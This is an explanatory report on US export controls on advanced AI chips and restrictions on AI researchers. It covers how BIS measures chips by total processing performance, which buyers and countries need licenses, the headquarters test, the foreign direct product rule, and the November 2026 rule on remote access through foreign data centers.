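# Export controls on AI chips and restrictions on AI researchers: what they cover and whom they affect

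## What is being restricted, and what do the basic terms mean?

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that require a company to get permission before sending certain chips to certain buyers abroad. Restrictions on AI researchers are a looser group of measures: visa rules, limits on what an employer may show a foreign colleague, and orders that forbid people to leave their own country. The United States writes most of the chip rules that matter, because American companies design the leading chips and supply much of the software and machinery for making them. China is the main target of those rules, and it also restricts some of its own experts.

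Governments concentrate on chips and people because the other ingredients of AI are hard to restrict. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, and data cross borders as files. Chips are physical goods, and developers need thousands of them at once to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Nvidia, the American company that designs the H100 chip, charted training speeds for clusters of up to 8,000 chips in its 2023 data sheet, and projected that a model with 395 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) would train in 20 hours on H100s, compared with seven days on the previous generation. Very few firms can manufacture such chips, and Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. Skilled people are also scarce, because much of the knowledge of how to keep thousands of chips working together through a long training run is never published,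 and only those who have done it can pass it on.

The American chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS most recently justified the chip rules in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since November 19, 2026, on the grounds that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, describes a broader aim of limiting what Chinese companies can build for civilian as well as military purposes. The official account has some support, since BIS exempted the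 recommendation systems of online shops and social networks from its new data-center control. But the same chips can train both military and commercial models, so a control on the chips cannot restrict one use without restricting the other.

The November 2026 rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules used "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434 changed the wording.

### How BIS measures a chip

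BIS defines the chips it controls mainly by their computing power. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), and the formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter does the calculation for every processing unit on the chip and adds up the results. "MacTOPS" is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist mostly of this operation. The industry counts it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. "2 × MacTOPS" is therefore usually the speed on the maker's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

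Nvidia's product page lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM version of the H100, which is made for large servers. According to a footnote in the data sheet, this figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. Without sparsity, the speed is half that. BIS tells exporters to use the figure without sparsity, so the calculation is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,830.

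At 8 bits, the same chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its rating is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip's rating from doubling merely because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. If the rating does differ between bit lengths, the highest rating counts.

The footnote about sparsity matters more than it may seem to. Multiply the headline figure by 16 and the H100 appears to have a TPP of 31,664. In January 2026 BIS set a limit of 21,000 for chips that it would consider licensing for China on a case-by-case basis, so the slip would put the H100 on the wrong side of the line. Either way the chip is far above 4,800, the level at which the strictest category of control begins for data-center chips. (BIS's own example of a chip at exactly 4,800 is one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.)

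TPP is a crude measure because it records a chip's theoretical peak performance but not how fast the chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips, both of which substantially affect training. BIS's January 2026 limit partly addresses this by also capping memory bandwidth.

### One shipment and its legal names

Suppose a distributor in California sells 1,000 H100s to a data-center company in Osaka. The distributor makes an export when the chips leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as sending an item out of the country in any manner. Even if the chips stop in Seoul on the way, the export counts as one to Japan. The Osaka company makes a reexport if it later ships 200 of the chips to Malaysia, and an in-country transfer if it sells 300 to a company in Tokyo. A change in the chips' use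 within Japan is also an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move.

Any of these steps may need a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether one is needed depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Japan is not on the list of countries for which chips like the H100 need a license based on destination alone, so an ordinary sale to a Japanese company can go ahead without one. Malaysia has been on the list since November 2026, when BIS added it and four other countries because of the risk of diversion, which means that chips go to a buyer or use that the license or the law does not allow.

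The Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a local company, over servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, contrary to the declaration. Under the EAR, that last leg would be a reexport.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines a license exception as an authorization to export or reexport, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a license. For example, the February 2025 text of the chip controls made an exception available for some powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The H100 is a data-center chip, so that exception would not help the distributor.

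If the buyer is in Shanghai instead, the distributor needs a license. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. For export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. The chance of approval depends on the review policy, which is the standard BIS applies to the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from the position that it will refuse, while case-by-case review has no such starting point, though BIS can still refuse.

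The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the default refusal of license applications to export some chips to China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that the change would make companies more likely to apply.

The H100 falls within the limits of that January 2026 rule, so the California distributor can get case-by-case review for its sale to Shanghai if it supplies a long set of certifications about supply, security and testing. The Osaka company faces a presumption of denial if it wants to send the same chips to the same buyer, because the rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States.

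Suppose, finally, that the chips stay in Osaka, but the company there is a subsidiary of a firm in Shenzhen. The original sale now needs a license. Under the headquarters test, BIS requires one for any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. The review policy is again a presumption of denial. Oddly, under the January 2026 rule, the Shenzhen firm has a better chance of getting H100s for a data center in China than for one in Japan.

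The Entity List also restricts buyers by identity, naming foreign organizations that may not receive specified items without a license. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS has to find an organization before listing it, so a new company under a new name can trade until BIS lists it. The headquarters test doesn't depend on a list, so it covers a Chinese company from its first day, but it also covers companies BIS has no particular complaint against.

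The Shenzhen firm could instead use the chips without receiving them, by renting time on them over a network from their Japanese owner. This is called remote access. The November 2026 rule now requires a license where a data center will supply such firms with large amounts of computing power.

### Why American law covers a chip from Taiwan

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan and can ship it to a customer without it entering the United States. The EAR cover everything inside the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 10 or 25 percent depending on the destination. These rules are not a secure basis for controlling a chip whose American contribution is mostly its design and the tools used to make it.

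BIS relies instead on the foreign direct product rule. The version for AI chips works in stages:

1. The item must be one that BIS controls as an advanced chip, or a computer or component containing one, or certain related technology.
2. It must be the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. Alternatively, it must come from a plant that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that has a "major component" of which this is true.
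3. Someone in the transaction must have "knowledge" that the item is going to a place within the rule's scope, and for these chips the scope is the whole world.

Most of the rule's reach comes from the second stage. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential American machine on the production line is therefore enough to bring a controlled chip under the EAR, no matter how little of the chip's value is American. Since American firms supply some of the most important chipmaking and testing equipment, a factory would find it very hard to make advanced chips without falling under the rule.

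A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. TSMC, for example, needs none to ship H100s directly to an ordinary Japanese company in Osaka. It needs one to ship them directly to Shanghai, and BIS treats exports from abroad like reexports, so it presumes denial. If the same chips first entered the United States and were exported from there, BIS would review the application case by case.

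The worldwide scope is fairly new. It comes from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced. BIS kept the worldwide scope when it formally repealed most of the rest of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

Taiwan and Malaysia have their own laws, and BIS has no police there. Under the EAR, complying with American rules does not excuse anyone from local law, or the other way round, and BIS officials who check shipments abroad are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. The Associated Press reported that Malaysia's government was examining whether companies had reexported chips as Malaysian law permits, which is a separate question from whether American law permits it. BIS can still put pressure on foreign companies and governments. It can put a company on the Entity List, and in the preamble to the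 November 2026 rule it warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions and new license requirements.

### Restrictions on people

Governments restrict researchers by keeping foreigners out, withholding knowledge from foreigners already in the country, and stopping their own nationals from leaving.

Visa and entry rules, which are part of immigration law, control who may enter a country. Officials decide whether to admit a person before that person has seen or done anything there.

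For foreigners already inside the United States, the main instrument is the deemed export, which comes under the same EAR as the chips. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a chip designer in California and a colleague shows her controlled design files, that legally counts as an export to China, even though nothing has left the building. The company needs whatever license it would need to send the files there. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to the rules, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen.

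The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. It also excludes published information and fundamental research. It goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if the engineer had since become a Canadian citizen, the company would have made an export to Canada. The separate American arms regulations are stricter and consider every country where a person has ever held citizenship.

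Governments also restrict their own citizens from leaving, because they treat them as assets. The most direct restriction is the exit ban, an order forbidding a named person to leave the country. China's exit rules are the leading example.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can set a threshold for total processing performance (TPP), and an engineer can check a chip against it. No comparable measure exists for people, so governments mostly rely on nationality, employer or field of work, which are poor guides to what someone knows or intends to do with that knowledge.

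### Turning points in the chip rules

- **October 7, 2022:** The Bureau of Industry and Security, as it recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), issues the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them.
- **October 2023:** BIS revises the chip controls, and in a companion rule the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and writes new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment.
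- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which also extends controls to the weights (the learned parameters) of some closed AI models.
- **January 16, 2025:** BIS sets out further checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips.
- **May 2025:** BIS, under the Trump administration, announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.
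- **November 19, 2026:** BIS restricts remote access through foreign data centers, adds license requirements for five countries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

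## Which AI chips need a license, and for which buyers?

BIS gives each controlled item a classification number, and exporters use it to find out which destinations need a license. The main numbers for AI hardware are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and components that contain them. A server with eight H100s therefore needs a license wherever the bare chips would. Some chips and servers already have another classification, for instance because they encrypt data. If they also meet the AI thresholds, BIS marks them with a ".z" so that exporters cannot rely on the milder classification.

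The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current thresholds, which combine TPP with performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only processor silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a maker can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap, older silicon.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A chip that misses those marks still falls under 3A090.b if it has either of these combinations:

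- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 500 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 8, which puts it in the stricter category even though its TPP is below 4,800. Its maker would have to spread the same performance over more than 2,500 square millimeters to leave both categories. That is about three times the area of the largest single piece that today's chipmaking machines can print.

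Chips for gaming PCs and other uses outside data centers fall under neither category unless their TPP reaches 4,800. In 2023, BIS also created an exception that let exporters send many 3A090.b chips to China after notifying the agency, so 3A090.a matters most in practice.

These thresholds replaced a test in the October 2022 rule that looked at how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded to that rule with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections put them just outside it. When BIS changed the test, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds.

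### Destinations and headquarters

Neither classification requires a license for most countries. BIS requires one for Macau, for China and the rest of Country Group D:5, and for Groups D:1 and D:4, except some allies in those groups. D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns. D:4 covers countries that raise missile-technology concerns and has long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Morrison Foerster describes this part of the November 2026 rule as a restoration, since the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older list with a worldwide requirement.

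The headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, was in doubt for about a year. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it from one section of the EAR to another. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the test still applied, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS received questions about this. On May 31, 2026, BIS published an answer saying that the test still applied to both categories of chip, the computers that contain them and the related ".z" items.

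Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) concludes that the original 2023 license requirement remains in full force. On BIS's reading, a distributor who shipped H100s to a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia in early 2026 without a license broke the rules, even though BIS had publicly shelved the regulation that then contained the headquarters test.

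### What an exporter must certify for a sale to China

The January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule kept the license requirement for China but changed how likely an application is to be approved. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS presumes denial for a chip that fails either test. DRAM is a chip's working memory, and its bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can exchange data with it. The total includes all the DRAM attached to the chip, so a maker can't get under the limit by moving some of it outside the chip's package.

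The application must also include several certifications. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer for use in the United States. This covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including ones far more powerful than the chip going to China. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese order won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Read strictly, the capacity condition is hard to meet when demand exceeds supply, because TSMC makes Nvidia's older and newer data-center chips on closely related production lines. It is much easier to meet with chips that are already in a warehouse.

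Exports of a given chip to China and Macau are also capped at 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The rule's preamble states the cap as an amount of product and the regulation states it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 400,000 to China. The count of American shipments starts when the chip first goes on sale in the United States and ends on the day of the application, so the cap is close to zero for a new model and grows as American shipments accumulate.

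According to the summary of the rule, the chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulation doesn't repeat this as a separate condition, but the cap has partly the same effect, because a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales to measure the cap against.

An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's specifications before each shipment is exported, although it may test a sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

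The remaining certifications concern the customer. The chips may not be for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers. It must also list every intended remote user with a location or ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

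If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Taken literally, the condition would stop them from publishing the weights of models they trained on rented H200s.

BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts of these certifications. It can fairly easily check shipments, stocks and laboratory reports in the United States. Checking who is using a data center in China is much harder, and the exporter mostly has to pass on what its customer says.

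### Three Nvidia chips

The H20 and H200 belong to Hopper, the same generation of chips as the H100. The B200 belongs to its successor, Blackwell. Applied to sales from the United States to China, the rules sort them like this:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Classification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below both 3A090 categories | License required by letter to Nvidia |
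| H200 | about 15,830 | 4,800 | 3A090.a | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 3A090.a | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it is well below both ceilings. BIS names it in the rule as an example of an eligible chip, along with AMD's MI325X.

The B200 exceeds the limits on both TPP and memory speed. It performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

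A chip can need a license even if it falls below the published thresholds, as Nvidia's H20 does. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins. Its density of about 2.9 is also just under the alternative test of 3.2. But Nvidia had cut the chip's processing speed and not its memory speed, which is higher than the H100's and matters a great deal for running a finished model, as opposed to training one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China.

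The January 2026 rule doesn't mention the H20, and its cap on volume would leave almost no room for a chip made for China.

### The government's share, and what Nvidia has sold

The US government has asked for money from these sales in addition to certifications. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China, which for Nvidia meant sales of the H20. For the H200, the government collects 25 percent as a tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the tariff would apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff was introduced alongside the January rule and used the same performance thresholds.

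This probably explains why BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would not be subject to a US tariff or tested in an American laboratory. The arrangement also has a legal advantage over the H20 deal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

Permission to sell led to few sales at first, partly because the Chinese government had its own controls. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and blocked imports of the H200 until the summer of 2026. In July 2026, six months after the rule, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a growing group of licensed buyers but negligible deliveries.

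In August, China began to let some H200 chips in. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and to Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat. The American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. Chips in Hong Kong would count as having reached China under American export law, but not under Beijing's import rules.

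By late August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but was still forecasting no data-center revenue from the country, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. But Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, which ended on October 25.

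China's licensed purchases made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, which is only a guess, China bought about 80,000 of them, fewer than a single company was reportedly allowed to buy. A 25 percent tariff on the whole amount would come to $600 million, but the actual tariff depends on the value declared at the border and on how many of the chips were H200s.

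On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Technopolis News notes that Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the H200 arrangement with President Trump, had stepped down as chief executive the week before, and that BIS had issued the November 2026 rule the previous day. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk. The company still had American approval when it stopped shipping, so the halt looks more like Nvidia's decision than the result of a new legal bar.

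For most of 2026, Beijing's limits probably restricted deliveries more than Washington's did. American licenses were available for months while almost no chips were delivered, and deliveries picked up soon after Beijing relaxed its block. This is only an inference from timing, and Li also mentions continued scrutiny in Washington.

### Five more countries

Chips can also reach China through countries where no license was needed. The November 2026 rule adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it, so a Malaysian company that sells its used H100s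 to another Malaysian company now needs a US license. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a 30-day grace period, under certain conditions.

A large exclusion covers companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Chips going to them don't need a license under this part of the rule, provided that the seller reports the transaction. For example, if an American cloud company and a local competitor had data centers on the same street in the Malaysian state of Johor, the American company could receive 10,000 Blackwell chips with only a report from the seller, while the competitor would have to apply for a license and wait.

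BIS has some reason to treat an American company's subsidiary differently from a local company, because the American parent has more to lose if its chips disappear and American authorities can reach it directly. Still, the exclusion is a crude way to prevent diversion, since a local company with excellent security doesn't qualify for it. The exclusion also applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American company that supplies Chinese firms with large amounts of computing power from Johor is still subject to the separate control on data centers.

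### Chips whose purpose the factory can't see

All of these rules depend on someone knowing what a given chip is, and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, may not know. It makes the silicon from a customer's design and often sends it to another company for packaging, which includes mounting the silicon, adding memory and connections, and testing the finished product. In 2024 it emerged that silicon TSMC had made for a Chinese design company was in AI processors from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

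The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Under its due diligence rule, a foundry or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-center chip in category 3A090.a. "Advanced" roughly means made with the production methods of the past decade, so the presumption also covers processors for phones and cars. Unless the presumption is rebutted, the company needs a license for a phone processor wherever it would need one for an H100.

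The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption in a rule that it published in April:

- The designer is on a list that BIS has approved.
- The designer counts as "authorized" because it meets criteria in the rule.
- An approved packaging company handles the chip and vouches for it.

The packager's assurance is based mainly on the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The packager can check this number itself, without trusting the designer's account of what the chip is for. The 2025 rule set the usual limit at 30 billion transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion.

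The November 2026 rule removes some of these routes for designers in places where AI chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, it affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and their remaining routes depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based. Because the five countries now have their own license requirement, a small design company in Singapore appears to lose options that a similar company in Japan keeps.

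The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the approved-packager route as a "fast track" for orders from chip designers in third countries. It reports that Washington has cut the route back sharply to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries, and that the change may hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. The worry about shell companies is plausible, because a new company in Singapore can look independent on paper, and a chip's transistor count can't be used to tell who owns the company that designed it. But BIS has responded by treating every unapproved designer in certain countries as suspect, even though most of them presumably have no hidden Chinese owner.

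### Companies that listed companies own

The Entity List has a similar weakness, because a listed company can do business through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, and that BIS modeled it on the Treasury Department's long-standing rule for financial sanctions. The rule also counted owners on BIS's separate list of military end users.

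The rule adds together the stakes held by listed companies. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent, so the restrictions apply even though neither owner has a majority. Exporters would have to research their customers' owners, and the owners of those owners, instead of searching a list for a name.

The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China, though the suspension covers affiliates in every country. Shortly before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the rule is not in effect, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

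DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also suspended its measures against certain blacklisted American companies for two more months, starting on November 10. It had listed 11 of them in April 2025, barring them from trade with China and from new investment there. The close timing suggests that the future of the affiliates rule depends more on the trade talks than on any new judgment about the risk from subsidiaries.

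The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for AI chips because the headquarters test already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule would make more difference for other goods, such as ordinary electronics and spare parts, which a listed company cannot buy freely but its unlisted subsidiaries often can.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

Other controls restrict what China's factories would need to make AI chips of their own. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed high-bandwidth memory under classification 3A090.c when it is sold separately from a processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, so the control depends heavily on covering foreign-made products. For chipmaking equipment,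 BIS relies more on allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The Netherlands has also required licenses for ASML's more advanced machines of the previous type since September 2023, and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Japan, home of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. BIS exempted both countries from its new direct product rules for equipment, which left their governments to decide what their companies may sell.

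## Does renting chips or using a model from abroad count as an export?

For years BIS's answer was no. In January 2009 it concluded in an advisory opinion, a written reply to a question about how the rules apply, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The conclusion follows fairly naturally from what an export is. A developer in Shanghai who rents a server in Osaka sends data and instructions and gets results back. The chips stay in Osaka, and their owner sends no controlled hardware, software or technology to China.

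BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

A Chinese company that could not buy any H100s could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them. There were some limits, such as BIS's May 2025 warning to chip sellers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would train models for a Chinese company's weapons or military-intelligence work. But ordinary commercial rentals were allowed, and the industry knew it. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told the Senate Banking Committee in December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. Huang also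 said that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which would mean that controlling only possession left a great deal uncontrolled.

The November 2026 rule is meant to bring protections for remote access further into line with the existing controls on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

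### What section 744.24 restricts

In the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centers that will rent them out in certain ways, and it restricts owners who later start to do so. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. That fairly describes the rule's effect on a large provider, although the rule works less directly. Wiley's lawyers therefore conclude that it narrows the old opinions considerably but does not, on its face, overturn them.

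An export, reexport or in-country transfer needs a license under this section if all of the following are true:

1. The items are chips in 3A090.a or 3A090.b, computers or components in 4A090, related ".z" items, or associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not included.
2. The items will go into use in a data center that gives certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP.
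3. Those customers have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.
4. The party making the export or transfer has "knowledge" of this at the time.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A distributor who sells 5,000 H100s to a new company in Osaka would therefore get little protection from deliberately not asking why all the company's salespeople work in Shenzhen. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

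The headquarters test works as it does for sales, so a Shenzhen firm cannot avoid the control by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The control also covers indirect access, so it still applies if a Japanese startup rents 2,000 H100s and passes them on to the Shenzhen firm. A company that is really headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent is outside the test, even if its founders and most of its engineers are Chinese.

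A supplier also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content. Morrison Foerster describes the control as a "see-through" provision, meaning it still applies to a covered American chip inside a foreign-made machine, however small the chip's share of the machine's value.

### How many chips make 12 million

The H100's exact TPP is 15,832. A provider can give a Chinese customer access to 757 H100s, for a total of 11,984,824, and stay below the threshold. One more chip raises the total to 12,000,656, which is over the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 94 servers are within the limit and 95 exceed it.

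Newer systems get there much faster. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips, each of which performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. The calculation is:

- one chip: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000
- one rack: 60,000 × 72 = 4,320,000
- two racks: 8,640,000
- three racks: 12,960,000

Three racks are therefore too many. The chip's highest rating counts, even though that rating is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. A provider who used the 16-bit speed instead, about 2,500 trillion operations, would get a TPP of only 40,000 per chip and wrongly conclude that four racks were allowed.

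Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 on 757 H100s would take about five months. V3 was one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training it took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which match the H100's processing speed. The threshold therefore allows serious training runs, though not competitive ones at the frontier. It is also looser than the controls on shipments, which require a license to send even one H100 to Shanghai.

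The provider must also count across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the Osaka company rents the Shenzhen firm 500 H100s in Osaka and 300 at a second site in Tokyo. The Osaka site supplies 7,916,000 of TPP and the Tokyo site 4,749,600, and the company doesn't need a license for either on its own. If the sites are linked, the total is 12,665,600 and the company needs a license.

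Digital links between the sites are enough, even if the sites are far apart. This puts pressure on providers to split up systems they have spent years joining together. If a Chinese customer can draw on a shared pool of 5,000 chips, the provider may have trouble showing that the customer's access stops at 757. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

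It is also unclear whether a provider must add up the computing power it rents to separate customers. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's account refers to "companies". A provider renting 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese startups would stay under the threshold if each customer counts separately, but would cross it with the second startup if it has to add them up. A cautious provider would add them up. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how BIS aggregates computing power as key issues for companies to raise in comments on the rule.

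### Chips that are already in place

The control still applies if a provider buys chips for one purpose and later uses them for another. If the Osaka company bought its H100s in 2024 for Japanese customers and decides in 2027 to rent 800 of them to the Shenzhen firm, it needs a license first, because the change of use is an in-country transfer. The requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

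Providers that were already above the threshold when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. They must have the license by then, not just have applied for it, and the timing depends partly on BIS. BIS says a provider that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". It may have chosen this unusual penalty because a provider that keeps serving an old customer has made no new export and no change in use, which gives BIS less basis for finding a violation. Cutting off the next shipment of chips is still a serious threat to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years.

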